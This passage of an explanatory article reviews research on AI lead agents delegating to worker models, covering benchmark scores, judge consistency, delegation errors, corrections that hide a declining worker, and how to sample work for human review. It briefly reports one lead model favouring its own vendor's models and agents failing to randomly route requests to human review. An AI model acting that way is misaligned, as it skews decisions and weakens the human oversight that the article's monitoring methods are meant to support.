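| Worker alone | 46.9 | 8.7% | $0.20 | $0.39 |
| Delegation without rules | 75.6 | 54.3% | $0.59 | $1.07 |
| Rules, $\delta$ = 0.10 | 65.4 | 54.3% | $0.60 | $0.98 |
| Rules, $\delta$ = 0.40 | 72.9 | 54.3% | $0.66 | $1.08 |
| Rules, $\delta$ = 0.75 | 78.5 | 60.9% | $0.67 | $1.19 |

On ViBench, the best setting beat the lead alone by 8.3 points and cost 19% less. But delegation without any rules achieved most of that gain, and adding the rules raised the score by only 2.9 points, for $0.08 more per application. On Terminal-Bench, 60.9% is 28 passes in 46 runs. The lead alone passed 25, and the lead with a list of subtasks but no worker passed 27, so the differences could easily be due to chance.

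At the 0.10 setting, the ViBench score was 4.8 points below the lead's own. The amount of delegation doesn't explain this, because the lead without rules handed off about as much work (12 hand-offs against 10) and scored 10 points higher. On the five applications that supplied the traces, the same setting had scored 82.5, and the best setting beat delegation without rules by 15.2 points instead of 2.9. A developer who tests the rules only on the tasks they were drawn from will overestimate how much they help.

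The results also depend on the pair of models. In a single run on ViBench with GPT-6.1 Sol leading GPT-6 Luna, the rules cut the cost by 63%, but the pair scored 5.2 points below Sol alone. Delegation can also be slow. The median Terminal-Bench task took 69 minutes with delegation at the best setting and 14 minutes with the lead alone.

Arya and Jain work at Georgian, an investment firm, and disclose that the firm has invested in Replit, the coding platform whose production traces supplied the ViBench tasks. This is another reason to replicate the results, though it doesn't make them wrong. Arya and Jain also didn't systematically check whether the lead followed its rules, though the traces could be used to do so.

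### Repeatable scores can still be wrong

Arya and Jain had the judge score the same work four more times and found an intraclass correlation of 0.97. A value of 1 would mean the scores differed only because the work differed, so this judge was very consistent. But they didn't compare its scores with human scores, and a consistent judge can make the same mistake every time.

Every repetition also produced the same rules at 0.75, but with savings this large, that says little about the judge. Its accuracy matters more at 0.40. If it had overrated the worker's backend logic by just over 0.8 points out of 10, the rule would have changed from "case by case" to "delegate". People should therefore check the scores for work that is close to a threshold. (The benchmark results in the table don't depend on this judge, because ViBench and Terminal-Bench have their own graders.)

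### Scoring the decision to delegate

A successful task can still include a pointless hand-off. Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MS-Eval*, measure the decision itself on 166 workplace tasks. Annotators decided that 89 of these needed workers and that the lead could do the other 77 efficiently alone. If $N$ is the set of tasks that need workers, $A$ the set that the lead can do alone, and $D$ the set in which the lead delegated, then

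$$\text{missed} = \frac{|N \setminus D|}{|N|}, \qquad \text{needless} = \frac{|A \cap D|}{|A|}$$

The table shows four of the eight models. The last two columns, calculated from the published indices, compare each model with the same model working alone, so 1 means no difference. They include only tasks in which the model delegated, and the cost figures include only successful runs.

| Lead | Missed | Needless | Success rate | Cost |
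|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 of 89 | 72 of 77 | 0.74 | 2.6 |
| GLM-5.3 | 8 of 89 | 50 of 77 | 1.03 | 1.5 |
| Kimi K3 | 45 of 89 | 13 of 77 | 1.29 | 0.96 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 71 of 89 | 7 of 77 | 0.75 | 1.7 |

GPT-5.6 Sol delegated almost everything, but its runs cost more and succeeded less often. Kimi K3 missed half of its supposed opportunities to delegate, yet it was the only model whose success, speed and cost all improved compared with working alone.

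The annotators' plans may not be the most cost-effective, either. When Ding and colleagues told DeepSeek-V4-Flash to follow the plans, it needed about 13% fewer sequential steps than when it worked alone, but it cost about 3.2 times as much and had almost the same success rate. The plans favored parallel work and a short context for the lead. A team that cares more about cost should decide for itself which tasks need a worker.

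Traces are necessary to credit delegation correctly. Across all eight models, Ding and colleagues found 625 cases in which access to workers coincided with a better result or a cheaper or faster success. In 305 of them, the lead hadn't used a worker.

A lead can also delegate at the right time to the wrong worker. In *DecisionBench*, Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026) let 11 models hand work to one another. They used a fifth of the tasks to measure each model's pass rate on seven skills, such as retrieving information. On the remaining tasks, they counted how often a lead chose the model with the best earlier pass rate on the needed skill.

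Leads that knew only the models' names chose the best one in 14.2% of delegations. The share rose to 29.5% when they could look up each model's past results, but was 20.8% when the prompt also included a description based on those results. Arya and Jain put their rules in the prompt, so it would be worth testing whether a lead does better by looking up the rules instead.

Average task quality hardly changed in any of these conditions. One reason is that the leads rarely delegated. Leads that could look up results delegated only 122 times, compared with 339 for those that knew only names, so the number of delegations to the best model fell from about 48 to 36. The model ranked best may also have been ranked there by luck. One profile gave Claude Opus 4.7 a pass rate of 82% on following company policy, but this was based on 9 passes in 11 runs, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from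 about 52% to 95%.

A lead may also favor some models for reasons unrelated to past results. GPT-5.5 chose models from its own vendor 3.65 times as often as expected by chance, although Gao and colleagues observed only 52 of its delegations.

### When correction hides a declining worker

The scores used to choose a worker should describe the worker's own output. By the time the shop uses a repair, a judge may have sent it back twice and the lead may have fixed the rest. Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, separates a worker's raw success rate $s$ from the quality delivered after correction. If the checks catch a share $c$ of the failures, and someone fixes every failure they catch, then

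$$\text{delivered} = s + (1-s)\,c$$

Suppose the shop's checks catch 90% of failures while a worker gets steadily worse.

| Month | Worker's raw success | Delivered quality | Corrections per 1,000 delegations |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | 90% | 99% | 90 |
| July | 80% | 98% | 180 |
| August | 70% | 97% | 270 |

The worker's failures have tripled, but delivered quality has fallen by only two points. If the checks had improved from catching 70% of failures in June to 90% in August, delivered quality would have been 97% in both months. A lead that relied on delivered quality would keep delegating to this worker even as its work needed more correction.

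The decline also uses up review capacity. To deliver quality $q$ by checking a random share of the work, the shop has to check at least

$$\frac{q - s}{(1-s)\,c}$$

of it. For a target of 95%, this is 56% in June and 93% in August. If the worker's raw success fell below 50%, even checking everything wouldn't be enough.

To see the decline, the shop has to record a verdict on the worker's first submission, before anyone corrects it. Azevedo suggests measuring a portion of uncorrected work or running a separate evaluation alongside the normal process. The paper's main tests are simulations built on its own assumptions, including a fixed catch rate, so they don't show how large the effect is in practice. The arithmetic is still a good reason to keep the two rates separate.

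### Which delegations should people review?

Having people read only the work that the judge flags finds many faults for the effort, but it doesn't show how many the judge missed. Suppose the judge flags 60 of 960 ordinary delegations, and people find that 40 of those are faulty. The judge's recall is 89% if the 900 that passed contain 5 more faulty ones, but only 29% if they contain 100, and reviewers who read only the 60 flagged cases can't tell which is true.

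*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) recommends giving every run a known, nonzero chance of human review. Each fault then counts in inverse proportion to that chance, so a faulty run that had a 1 in 9 chance of review counts as nine.

Suppose the shop delegates 1,000 tasks a month and has time to review 200. It could review every high-stakes task, such as moving money or deleting customer data, along with any others the judge flags and a random sample of the rest.

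| Group | Delegations | Reviewed | Faults found | Estimated faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High stakes | 40 | 40 | 4 | 4 |
| Flagged | 60 | 60 | 40 | 40 |
| Passed | 900 | 100 at random | 2 | 18 |
| Total | 1,000 | 200 | 46 | 62 |

The estimated fault rate is 6.2%. The judge caught about 40 of the 58 faults in ordinary work, a recall of 69%. That recall is very uncertain after one month, because 2 faults in 100 is compatible with about 2 to 63 missed faults among the 900. If the same rates continued for six months, the range for missed faults would narrow to about 9 to 31 a month, and recall would be between about 56% and 81%.

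High-stakes work needs review even when the judge passes it, because a fault in it can cost much more. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) argues that priority should depend on the chance that the work is wrong, the impact of an error, whether a reviewer can do anything about it, and the cost of review. If two in three flagged notes are faulty and a faulty one costs €20, the expected loss is about €13 per flagged note. A refund batch with a 2% chance of a €2,000 mistake has an expected loss of €40. People should review the flagged notes and the refund batch before the shop uses them, but the random sample can wait until afterwards because its main purpose is measurement.

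If reviewers fall behind, they should take the riskiest cases first. In a simulation with an AI auditor, *Does Splitting a Triage Decision Across Agents Hide Bias* (2026) reports 91.7% coverage when the queue is ordered by risk and 65.6% when it is ordered by arrival, with the same capacity. The shop should still protect the time for reviewing the random sample, or it will lose its only measure of missed faults. Work that nobody has reviewed yet must not count as approved.

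The sample can also favor groups of work whose outcome is harder to predict. Under Ameur and colleagues' rule, the review rate is proportional to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, where $p$ is the predicted chance of a fault. A group with a 10% chance would be reviewed at about three times the rate of a group with a 1% chance. The shop would have to estimate these chances from a first round of random reviews. In one of the paper's simulations, with 20,000 runs, this approach had almost no benefit over a uniform sample, so a uniform sample is a sensible start at 1,000 delegations a month.

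If the shop divides its sample by type of work, it needs to review some work of every type. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) requires at least one review per group, though one review is little evidence about a group. The shop also has to store each delegation's group and chance of selection to weight the results later. *Harness-Bench* (2026) does this for a sample of agent runs that deliberately includes more failures and partial successes than full successes.

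A program, not the lead, should draw the sample. *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents* (2026) includes a test in which agents had to send about 1% or 0.5% of customer requests to human review at random. The title is the study's conclusion.

The developers should also decide in advance when to analyze the results. If they check every day and stop as soon as one worker looks worse, they will often be wrong. Ameur and colleagues simulated this kind of repeated checking by recalculating ordinary 95% intervals after every run, up to 3,000 runs. Every interval contained the true value in only 53.5% of trials. A method designed for constant checking achieved 99.5%, but with wider intervals.

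These reviews can correct the scores behind the delegation rules, but only for work that the worker still receives. Once a rule reserves all backend logic for the lead, the worker produces no new backend traces, and nobody will notice if a later version of the worker has become good at backend work. The shop can avoid this by occasionally giving the worker a backend task on a copy of the system and having people score the result.
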